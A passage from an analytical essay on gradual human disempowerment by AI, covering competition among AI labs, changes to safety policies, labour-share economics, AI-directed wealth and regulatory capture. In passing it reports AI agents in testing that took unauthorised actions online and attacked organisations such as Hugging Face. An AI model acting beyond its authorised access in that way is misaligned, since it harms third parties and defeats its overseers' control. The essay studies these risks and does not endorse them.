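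Critch tells three versions of the story. In the second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up, governments demand detailed reports, and some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Countries with stricter rules then loosen them or lose importance, and shutting the companies down would mean civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to increase production rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. He concludes that fixing or shutting down a single company would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

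The argument is weakest on the companies' objectives. Competition explains why firms would automate, but a fully automated firm could trade as fast as any other and still spend its profits as its human shareholders wished. Critch therefore has to add that the firms' real objectives are products of training that nobody fully understands. He also acknowledges research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and that its effects are likely to differ between industries. Whether it raises or lowers standards at AI companies is partly an empirical question, and there was evidence for both in 2026.

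### What the AI companies did in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold. At first, competitors seemed to be pushing each other towards higher safety standards, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

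Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as protecting its models against theft by the most capable states. A later revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to be undercut, though the document concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

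Under the revised policy, Anthropic will try to meet stricter industry-wide standards when it is confident that the other relevant developers are meeting them too. In the lending game, this is closer than the old pledge to the strategy that sustains cooperation, because a firm that keeps review no matter what lets its rival collect 4 forever. But a conditional promise works only if the firm can check what others do and the others believe the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises by any laboratory worthless.

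Version 3.4 also prepares for AI to take over AI research. One of its thresholds is reached when Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI has doubled the pace of progress. The document warns that by then, AI systems might be doing much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic would then be relying partly on evidence from its own systems to judge whether to trust them, and a rival willing to accept such evidence sooner would have a head start.

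Even so, the leading companies slowed down more than once in the second half of 2026. OpenAI and then Anthropic temporarily halted some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, after AI agents in testing environments took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but added that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement. People were already discussing "pacing the frontier" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,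 quickly agreed.

On 30 November, Amodei went further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the delay is at least six weeks, that no incident prompted it, and that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up some of the lost time.

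The reinforcement-learning pauses are weak evidence of cooperation, because a company whose agents are breaking into other people's systems has its own reasons to stop and fix them, whatever its rivals do. The November delay is better evidence because no accident forced it, though its cost is hard to estimate. Hornstein found in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges had unsettled some buyers. But Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, which also mentions a favourable broker's report and the company's inclusion in a stock index that day. The article quotes Reed Albergotti, a Semafor editor, who argues that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, racing currently pays less than the 4 in the lending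 game, and the companies may abandon their restraint if the payoffs change.

Amodei doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough, so he wants federal law to require restraint. Two of his proposals address problems that appear in the models above. Independent assessors would work inside each company, with an employee's access, and check whether it follows the rules, so breaches would be noticed sooner. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors, which would reduce the advantage of developing such a model first.

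OpenAI responded within hours, proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI also promised to publish a regular measure of how well its models predict text, as a rough equivalent of an IQ score. Companies would need some such measure to agree on a limit. But without an agreement, it would give rivals the knowledge that makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate the measure differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

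### Do only a few have to agree?

Only a handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable models, so a deal among them looks much easier than one among all the world's employers. Armstrong and colleagues' model mostly supports this, since the risk usually falls as teams drop out or merge. A small group is also easier to watch. However, the lending game has only two players, and cooperation still fails when they meet only once or can't see what the other is doing, so even a small group needs a reason to keep to a deal.

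Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could be breaking the law against cartels, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Other companies gain from speed. Nvidia sells the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. The group of leading companies may also grow. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier and let regulators decide where that begins, but any company just outside the line would be free to catch up.

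A deal among developers would also cover only part of the problem. It could delay more capable systems for everyone, giving other institutions time to adapt. But thousands of insurers, hospitals, retailers and government departments each decide how much to delegate to models already on sale, and few can see how carefully their competitors check AI decisions. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI kept every promise they made in 2026, two lenders using their models would still have to decide whether to keep paying people to review loans.

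## What does a lightly regulated market do when AI replaces human work?

When a lender replaces its loan reviewers with AI, they lose their wages and their say in who gets credit. If only a few lenders do this, the reviewers can look for other jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers what happens if most employers do the same and AI can do the other jobs too. The paper's default case is close to laissez-faire, a policy of leaving the adoption of AI and the division of its gains to the market.

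### From lost wages to lost influence

Customers now have money to spend mainly because they work. In the US, workers receive 60% of output and consumers buy 70% of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how both shares could fall if AI replaces human work.

1. AI takes over work of nearly every kind. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work that the machines couldn't do. AI may be able to do that work as well.

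2. Firms then pay for computing instead of labour, so workers receive a smaller share of national income.

3. Households have less to spend, unless they get income from shares or from the state.

4. Firms produce and invest for whoever still has money. More of the economy's effort goes into things like data centres that serve other automated firms, and less into what households want.

5. People's deliberate means of steering the economy weaken too. A boycott by people with little money costs a company little, and an industry that people refuse to work in can run on AI labour.

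This could happen without anyone wishing people harm. Total output would probably grow quickly, and for a long time people might lose only in relative terms. They would become poorer in absolute terms if automated firms outbid them for things that stay scarce. Suppose a family can afford 20 cents for a unit of electricity and a data centre can earn 50 cents from it. The power company will sell to the data centre unless the family matches its price or the law prevents the sale. Heating could stay expensive even if entertainment became almost free.

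Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons to expect firms to move in this direction. Two of them, competition and falling investment in skills that AI may soon replace, also apply to the lenders. A third is scale, since a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing, while each new human specialist needs years of training.

Governments also regulate human labour heavily and AI hardly at all. Suppose a worker would do a job for $100 a day after tax, but income tax, social contributions and safety rules bring the employer's cost to $150. An AI system that does the same job for $120 will replace the worker, although it costs more than the worker was asking for. Because the law already taxes and regulates human work, leaving AI alone gives it an advantage over workers.

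### Would wages fall?

Step 2 may not hold, because machines have often raised wages. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that the effect depends on whether capital, meaning everything productive except labour, complements labour or substitutes for it. As long as production needs people, adding capital makes labour more valuable. It also makes each unit of capital less valuable, because there are too few people to use it all, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands.

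In a standard formula from growth theory, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^ρ, where K is capital, L is labour, and ρ is negative if the two are complements and positive if they are substitutes. Suppose labour starts with 60% of income and capital per worker rises tenfold. If ρ is −1, labour's share rises to 94%. If ρ is 0.5, it falls to 32%, or to 13% if capital per worker instead rises a hundredfold.

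Wages can rise even when workers' share of income falls. In the tenfold case with ρ at 0.5, output per worker grows so much that wages rise by 86%. But wages fall when a machine can do a whole job, because employers won't pay a person more than the machine costs, and machines keep getting cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on 2024 simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Wages rise at first because cheap machine output makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. They collapse before AI has taken over the last task, when too many workers are competing for too few tasks. Several years of rising pay would therefore be equally consistent with their argument and with the optimistic view that AI will keep complementing people.

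Trammell thinks labour and capital have been complements so far, and cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found strong support for this in the United States. If some important goods and services still depend on human work after AI arrives, people's share of income could rise. The share going to the owners of machines approaches 100% only when the need for human labour no longer limits the production of anything. The essay assumes this will happen but doesn't predict when.

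### What the employment data showed in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for early signs of replacement in records from the payroll company ADP, which covered millions of US workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job loss. But since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while growing by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

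The details partly fit the idea that AI is replacing labour. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing existing staff. Young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on knowledge learned through practice. But people gain that practical knowledge by starting as juniors, so hiring fewer of them could leave fewer experienced workers later.

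Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes David Deming of Harvard, who thinks junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared and suspects remote work. The article also cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. EPI's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, although AI affects fewer of their jobs. The rise is also modest. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) puts the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 at a little over 5%.

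*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, finds that the gap remains after controlling for remote work and rising interest rates, and after excluding technology firms. By November 2022, young workers in AI-exposed jobs had only returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the later decline took them below it. But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the paper's sample than in national surveys. The paper doesn't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

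Even if AI caused the whole gap, this would be evidence for the first step of Kulveit's argument in some occupations, but hardly any evidence for the second. The study measures employment and base pay, and finds little change in pay so far. If firms hire fewer beginners and pay experienced staff more, labour's share of national income can stay the same. An early fall in hiring is also a poor guide to where employment will settle, because new jobs may take longer to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, and compares employment at existing and new firms in US industries from 1978 to 1998.

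### If people own the machines

Even if human wages disappear, Tom Davidson doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems would end up with the money. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have very capable AI systems invest it for them. If the law let AI systems earn wages, competition would keep those wages low, because anyone could build more computers and run more copies until an AI system's pay barely covered the cost of running it. If AI systems still earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the proceeds to people.

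Davidson thinks competition doesn't change this, because an owner can keep up with rivals by letting AI systems run a business without oversight and still collect the profit.

He accepts that most people could still lose out, since few of them own much capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, according to Trammell, and in 2022, 42% owned no stocks. About half of the poorest half's wealth is in housing, and a cheap house doesn't help build or run AI. The fastest-growing companies are often private, so only large investors can buy into them. Poor countries would also fare badly. They have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their underused labour more productive, which stops working once machines can replace that labour.

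Davidson concludes that the economic argument implies that power would become concentrated, not that all people would lose control. A family without wages or shares would be little better off with concentrated power than if everyone lost control, but human owners could still choose to share their wealth, and a government could still make them.

### The aristocrats' mistake

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that capital owners would keep what they have. Landed aristocrats were very well placed when the Industrial Revolution began, because they owned most of the capital and controlled the government, and industry needed enormous investment. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force at best.

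He thinks this was partly because land gave way to new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways. A landowner could in principle have bought a share of every new business, but most growth came from firms that started small and expanded out of their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to invest. Index funds have the same weakness today, because they hold established companies and miss most startups.

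Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, because they knew what a field would yield in wheat but not what a factory on it would earn. The factory's owner kept the difference. Millidge expects independent AI agents to similarly keep some of what they produce and reinvest it. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds. He thinks existing owners today probably get less than 50% of new value.

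People might lose control of companies even before they lose ownership. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies have little reason to follow what any one company does, and its managers know far more about it than the shareholders do. AI managers would widen that gap in knowledge. Even so, Millidge expects people to live better during this transition than they do now, and he thinks it would take decades or centuries.

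The precedent is open to dispute. In the LessWrong comments on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that he was counting only the survivors, and pointed to the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. One of them asked for figures on what typically happened to aristocrats, which would be more useful than examples from either side.

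A more serious objection in the same discussion is that the aristocrats lost to people who wanted the wealth for themselves. If a class owns a given share of the capital, and the same share of industrialists and workers is devoted to making that class richer, there is no reason for it to fall behind. AI systems that reliably served their owners would be such workers. The leak Millidge describes needs AI agents that keep their earnings, and he sees little direct economic incentive to build them. He thinks they could come from mistakes, hostile people, or firms gradually allowing their systems more autonomy. People could also create them on purpose. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents rights such as owning themselves and making contracts.

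### How much would have to escape?

A simple calculation shows why the two sides reach different conclusions. Suppose people direct 99% of all wealth and AI-directed funds hold the other 1%. A fund counts as AI-directed if nobody can in practice withdraw the money or change its purpose, whatever its legal terms. Both groups earn the same return, but people consume 3% of their wealth each year and the funds consume nothing.

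The returns cancel out, so after *t* years people have 99 × e^(−0.03*t*) times as much as the funds. The shares are equal when this ratio reaches 1, after ln(99)/0.03, or about 153, years. If the gap is 10% a year instead of 3%, perhaps because the funds also earn more, it takes about 46 years.

| Years | People's share, 3% gap | People's share, 10% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 25 | 98% | 89% |
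| 50 | 96% | 40% |
| 100 | 83% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 20% | almost 0% |

With the smaller gap, people lose only three percentage points in the first fifty years. They may also not mind, because if everyone earns 5%, people's wealth still grows by 2% a year and is about 21 times its starting level by the time the funds catch up.

If the funds start with 0.01% of all wealth instead of 1%, their share takes about 307 years to equal people's, which is only twice as long. But if the funds start with nothing and no wealth ever passes to them, people keep 100% forever, however much they consume. Davidson assumes this, while Millidge assumes that some wealth will always pass to the funds.

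The same arithmetic applies among people. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that wealth shares would stay roughly fixed after full automation, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. But shares would stay fixed only if everyone also saved at the same rate. Trammell expects nearly all wealth to end up with those among the wealthiest who save most and invest for the longest term. A family that spent nothing from its investments would keep pace with the AI-directed funds, while people who lived on theirs would fall behind both. Most people's share of human wealth could therefore shrink towards nothing even if human ownership as a whole remained safe.

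The result changes a great deal if a government taxes the funds and gives the money to people, who go on consuming 3% of their wealth. If the tax takes less than 3% of the funds' wealth each year, people's share settles at that percentage divided by the gap. At 3% or more, the funds' share shrinks. A 50% tax on a 5% return takes 2.5% of wealth, so people would keep at least 83%. With a gap of 10%, the same tax would leave them only 25%. Davidson's remedy therefore works under fairly ordinary assumptions, provided the government can collect the tax from funds that nobody controls.

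### Who enforces the claim?

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised this problem in the comments on Davidson's post. He wrote that property rights and taxes last only as long as the state enforces them, though people in Britain and the United States tend to think of property rights as very stable. People living on dividends and benefits would depend on the state more than they did when they lived on wages. Davidson replied that property already depends on the state completely. The reply was that losing your savings is survivable if you can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. That seems right. Courts protect a worker's pay too, but an employer who needs the work has its own reason to keep paying.

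A legal claim can also outlast the power that once came with it. Kulveit's example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the thirteenth century the king had a large say in how officials collected customs and could spend the money himself. Today the monarch's title is still in the authority's name, but the monarch no longer has those powers. People might own the AI economy in much the same way, with income arriving in their name but no influence over how it was earned or used.

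Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost much of their power through force or the threat of it. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to those two. The monarchy is therefore a poor precedent for gradual loss of power, though it is still a good example of a title that no longer carries control.

*Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) gives a more general reason to distrust ownership on paper. It argues that property is safe because courts will punish a thief even when the punishment costs society much more than the theft. Political power depends on what would happen in the worst case, while economists usually ask what is worth doing at the margin. The essay uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and carry out your plans even when others act against you. The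 United States gave up some autonomy by buying manufactured goods from abroad, until even most of its military supply chains depended on Chinese production.

The essay's worst-case test is relevant to the owner Davidson describes, who earns the best return by giving up all oversight. The essay isn't a reply to Davidson, though, and it leaves most of its points about AI undeveloped. Giving up oversight loses the owner nothing in an ordinary year. But if the managers, or whoever controls them, stop paying, an owner who can neither understand the business nor run it without them can turn only to the courts and the police.

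It also gives a reason to be careful with taxes. A recurring tax on land forces its owners to keep earning money, so a community that lives cheaply on its own land may have to sell. People without wages would face the same problem if the tax covered their homes as well as AI-directed funds, and the likely buyers would be people with income from AI. The essay also warns that new taxes on what people already own make property rights harder to defend against the state. A government could tax the funds and spare the homes, but citizens would be relying on it to keep doing so once it no longer needed their work or taxes.

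## Why might governments fail to correct the course?

Suppose a country requires lenders to keep human review of their loan decisions. The rule could fail because inspectors accept a list of reviewers on the payroll as proof of review. Even if inspectors understand the problem, it could fail because the regulator lets the lenders' own lawyers define "review". It could also fail because the treasury depends on the profits of automated lenders, so ministers lose little when borrowers complain. People discussing AI and government often treat these failures as one, but they need different remedies. Better training would help ignorant inspectors but wouldn't fix a regulator that serves the lenders. Even an honest and expert regulator can't do much if the government no longer has a reason to support it.

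### Regulators who know too little

Kulveit and colleagues expect "governance gaps", because AI may spread faster than regulators can adapt and its complexity makes it hard to inspect. The European Union is a good place to look for these gaps because it passed a broad AI Act in 2024, before most governments had any comparable law. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

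Before the end of the month, the Commission's AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. As Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, the office sent one set to developers, asking about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such requests come before formal proceedings and don't establish that anyone broke the law.

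A harder case followed in October, when the Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had attacked other organisations during tests. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market but not models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened at Hugging Face. That reading may extend rules written for products to damage caused by experiments, but a court could reject it.

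Meanwhile, the EU postponed the part of the AI Act most relevant to lenders. Its duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used to judge creditworthiness or job applicants, were mostly due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that amendments had moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, while critics saw a concession to industry, so the delay can look like either incompetence or capture. The amendments also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The EU thus acted faster against a visible abuse than on the everyday delegation of decisions to AI.

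Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this preference for visible crises over slow structural risks could cause people to lose control. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make the latest crisis seem more urgent than it is. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention, until institutions have no one left who can do that work. The institutions then delegate more to AI, which continues to apply values that people specified years earlier and may have since revised. In the paper's simulation, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from any government's record, so they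 are weak evidence about when control would be lost or whether safeguards would fail.

Visible crises also helped prompt government action in 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into several AI companies after the attack on Hugging Face. Without the attack, officials might have waited much longer to investigate.

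But accidents mostly prompt rules against similar accidents. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducted a cyberattack or took harmful action without meaningful human oversight. People could slowly lose influence without any event that causes deaths, injuries or property damage, so a company could meet all the bill's duties on catastrophic risk while contributing to that loss.

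The draft would also require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, give them full access to records, staff and systems, and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. This is serious oversight, but the auditors would be checking whether each company followed its own safety plan. A good audit could therefore come to be treated as a measure of safety even if the plan was inadequate.

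Regulators short of experts have a reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that it can analyse large amounts of data without rest and apply rules more consistently than officials do. An agency that used AI to read companies' filings might catch more violations. But it would also have more trouble noticing a mistake that its own system shared with the systems it was checking, especially if it had let its human specialists go.

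### Regulators who serve the industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries typically acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make this regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than officials, and wealth concentrated in a few firms. The AI industry meets all three. Officials who recognise how little they know ask for help from people who know more, many of whom work for the companies, so officials' lack of knowledge can lead to capture even without bribery.

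Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, 13 described advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 described influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave regulation weak or missing. Their opinions are informed, but they can't show how much policy would have differed without this influence. Clarke points out that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were considering new rules. That shows how much the company cared about the result, but not whether the money changed it.

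People also move between industry and government, a pattern known as the revolving door. David Sacks came from venture capital and, as the White House's AI adviser, defended its plans for AI legislation in March 2026. His earlier career may have shaped his views, or the president may have chosen him for views he already held.

The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws, known as pre-emption, is more informative because it has produced wins and losses. Several states acted before Congress did. California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

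Technology companies have a reasonable complaint about such variety. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do so. He was speaking at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He wants one national standard. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes most of the attempts to create one, and the table below lists them with the June draft.

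| Date | Federal action | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill | States remain free to legislate |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order | The Justice Department must challenge state laws, and states with "onerous" ones lose some broadband funding |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a framework to Congress | Would override state laws it considers too burdensome |
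| June 2026 | Two members of the House, one from each party, publish a draft bill | Would freeze state laws on AI development for three years |
| July 2026 | The same two members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| November 2026 | The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlines a revision | Would let stricter state laws stand |

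Most of this dispute concerns how companies develop AI, whereas gradual loss of control depends more on how other institutions use it. The June draft would have left states free to regulate use, but the March framework would have partly restricted them. *The Politics of AI Regulation* (The National Law Review, 2026) summarises the framework as saying that states should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. A lender may lawfully decide on a loan, so a state that required human review only when AI made the decision might have broken this rule. The framework left states in charge of their own use of AI, for example in policing and schools.

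State legislatures have given way to federal pressure more than once. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. A privacy group complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

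Industry has also lost some of these fights. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it. The sponsor of Utah's bill, Doug Fiefia, then won nearly 70% of the vote against a sitting senator in a Republican primary, and he plans to bring the bill back. A captured government would presumably have given the companies more than this. Where the companies did get what they wanted, the reason could also be that the administration sincerely believes regulation would make the country lose its lead over China.

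Nvidia seems to have had more success. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive. Commerce Department agents also spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the transfer.

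By late November, after newspapers had investigated the exports, the Commerce Department had restricted trade with Megaspeed, and members of both parties wanted tighter controls. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and were promising to investigate, and Nvidia was looking for Democratic lobbyists.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives the companies more freedom than any of the laws above. In one page, it commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. The best argument for this approach, which the article also gives, is that detailed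 technical rules could soon be obsolete and that many regulated industries already rely on independent audits, although the law often requires the audits in those industries.

The accord became more specific in December. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can now tell whether a company has missed a deadline, but missing one is still not illegal.

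### Can strict rules entrench the largest firms?

Some people who worry about capture would prefer less regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that legislators who rush to respond to public fears may write rules that dominant companies can use to their advantage. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has similarly warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more sales than a start-up can.

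This objection is weaker against the main American bills than against regulation in general, because the bills exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the June draft put its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A growing company's costs would still jump when it crossed such a threshold. The objection is stronger against laws that also apply to every hospital or employer that uses AI.

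Other groups could capture a regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will threaten the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who might use a central AI regulator to protect themselves. The paper gives this as a reason not to create one. The effect on gradual loss of control is more ambiguous. If lawyers persuaded a regulator to keep AI out of the courts, their clients would pay more, but the legal system would still depend on people.

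### What regulation has achieved in other industries

Governments have successfully regulated complicated technologies before. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. Her refusal largely spared the United States the birth defects the drug caused elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Commercial flying became far safer over several decades as authorities certified aircraft, licensed pilots and investigated crashes. Governments have also reformed regulators with conflicting aims. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

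Regulators in all of these industries have been captured or have relied too heavily on company expertise. The US aviation authority let Boeing do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A Japanese parliamentary commission blamed the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. The failures led to reform in both countries, but only after a disaster that nobody could overlook.

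The comparison is therefore encouraging for dangers such as AI models that might help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, because regulators can test for those dangers and investigate when something goes wrong. It is less encouraging for slow changes that produce no single accident to investigate. Medicine comes closest to solving that problem. Drug trials compare people who took a drug with people who didn't, which can reveal harm that no single patient would notice. A government could do something similar by introducing AI into some agencies before others, but it couldn't keep half the economy free of AI as a control group.

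The governments responsible for these successes also depended on the people they were protecting, and that dependence might not last. The same passengers and patients paid taxes, did the country's work and served in its army.

### A state that no longer needs its people

Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 60 of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. A general strike that stops a quarter of the 60 costs the government 15, so it gains by granting a demand that costs 10. Later, taxes on AI profits raise total revenue to 200, while revenue from workers falls to 20. The same strike now costs only 5, so the government has less reason to grant the demand, even though it can more easily afford to.

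*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives a formula for the maximum share of national output that a government could raise by taxing labour: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Here α is capital's share of income and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 20%, the maximum falls from 46% of output to 18%. The government would then have to raise money elsewhere, most obviously by taxing AI.

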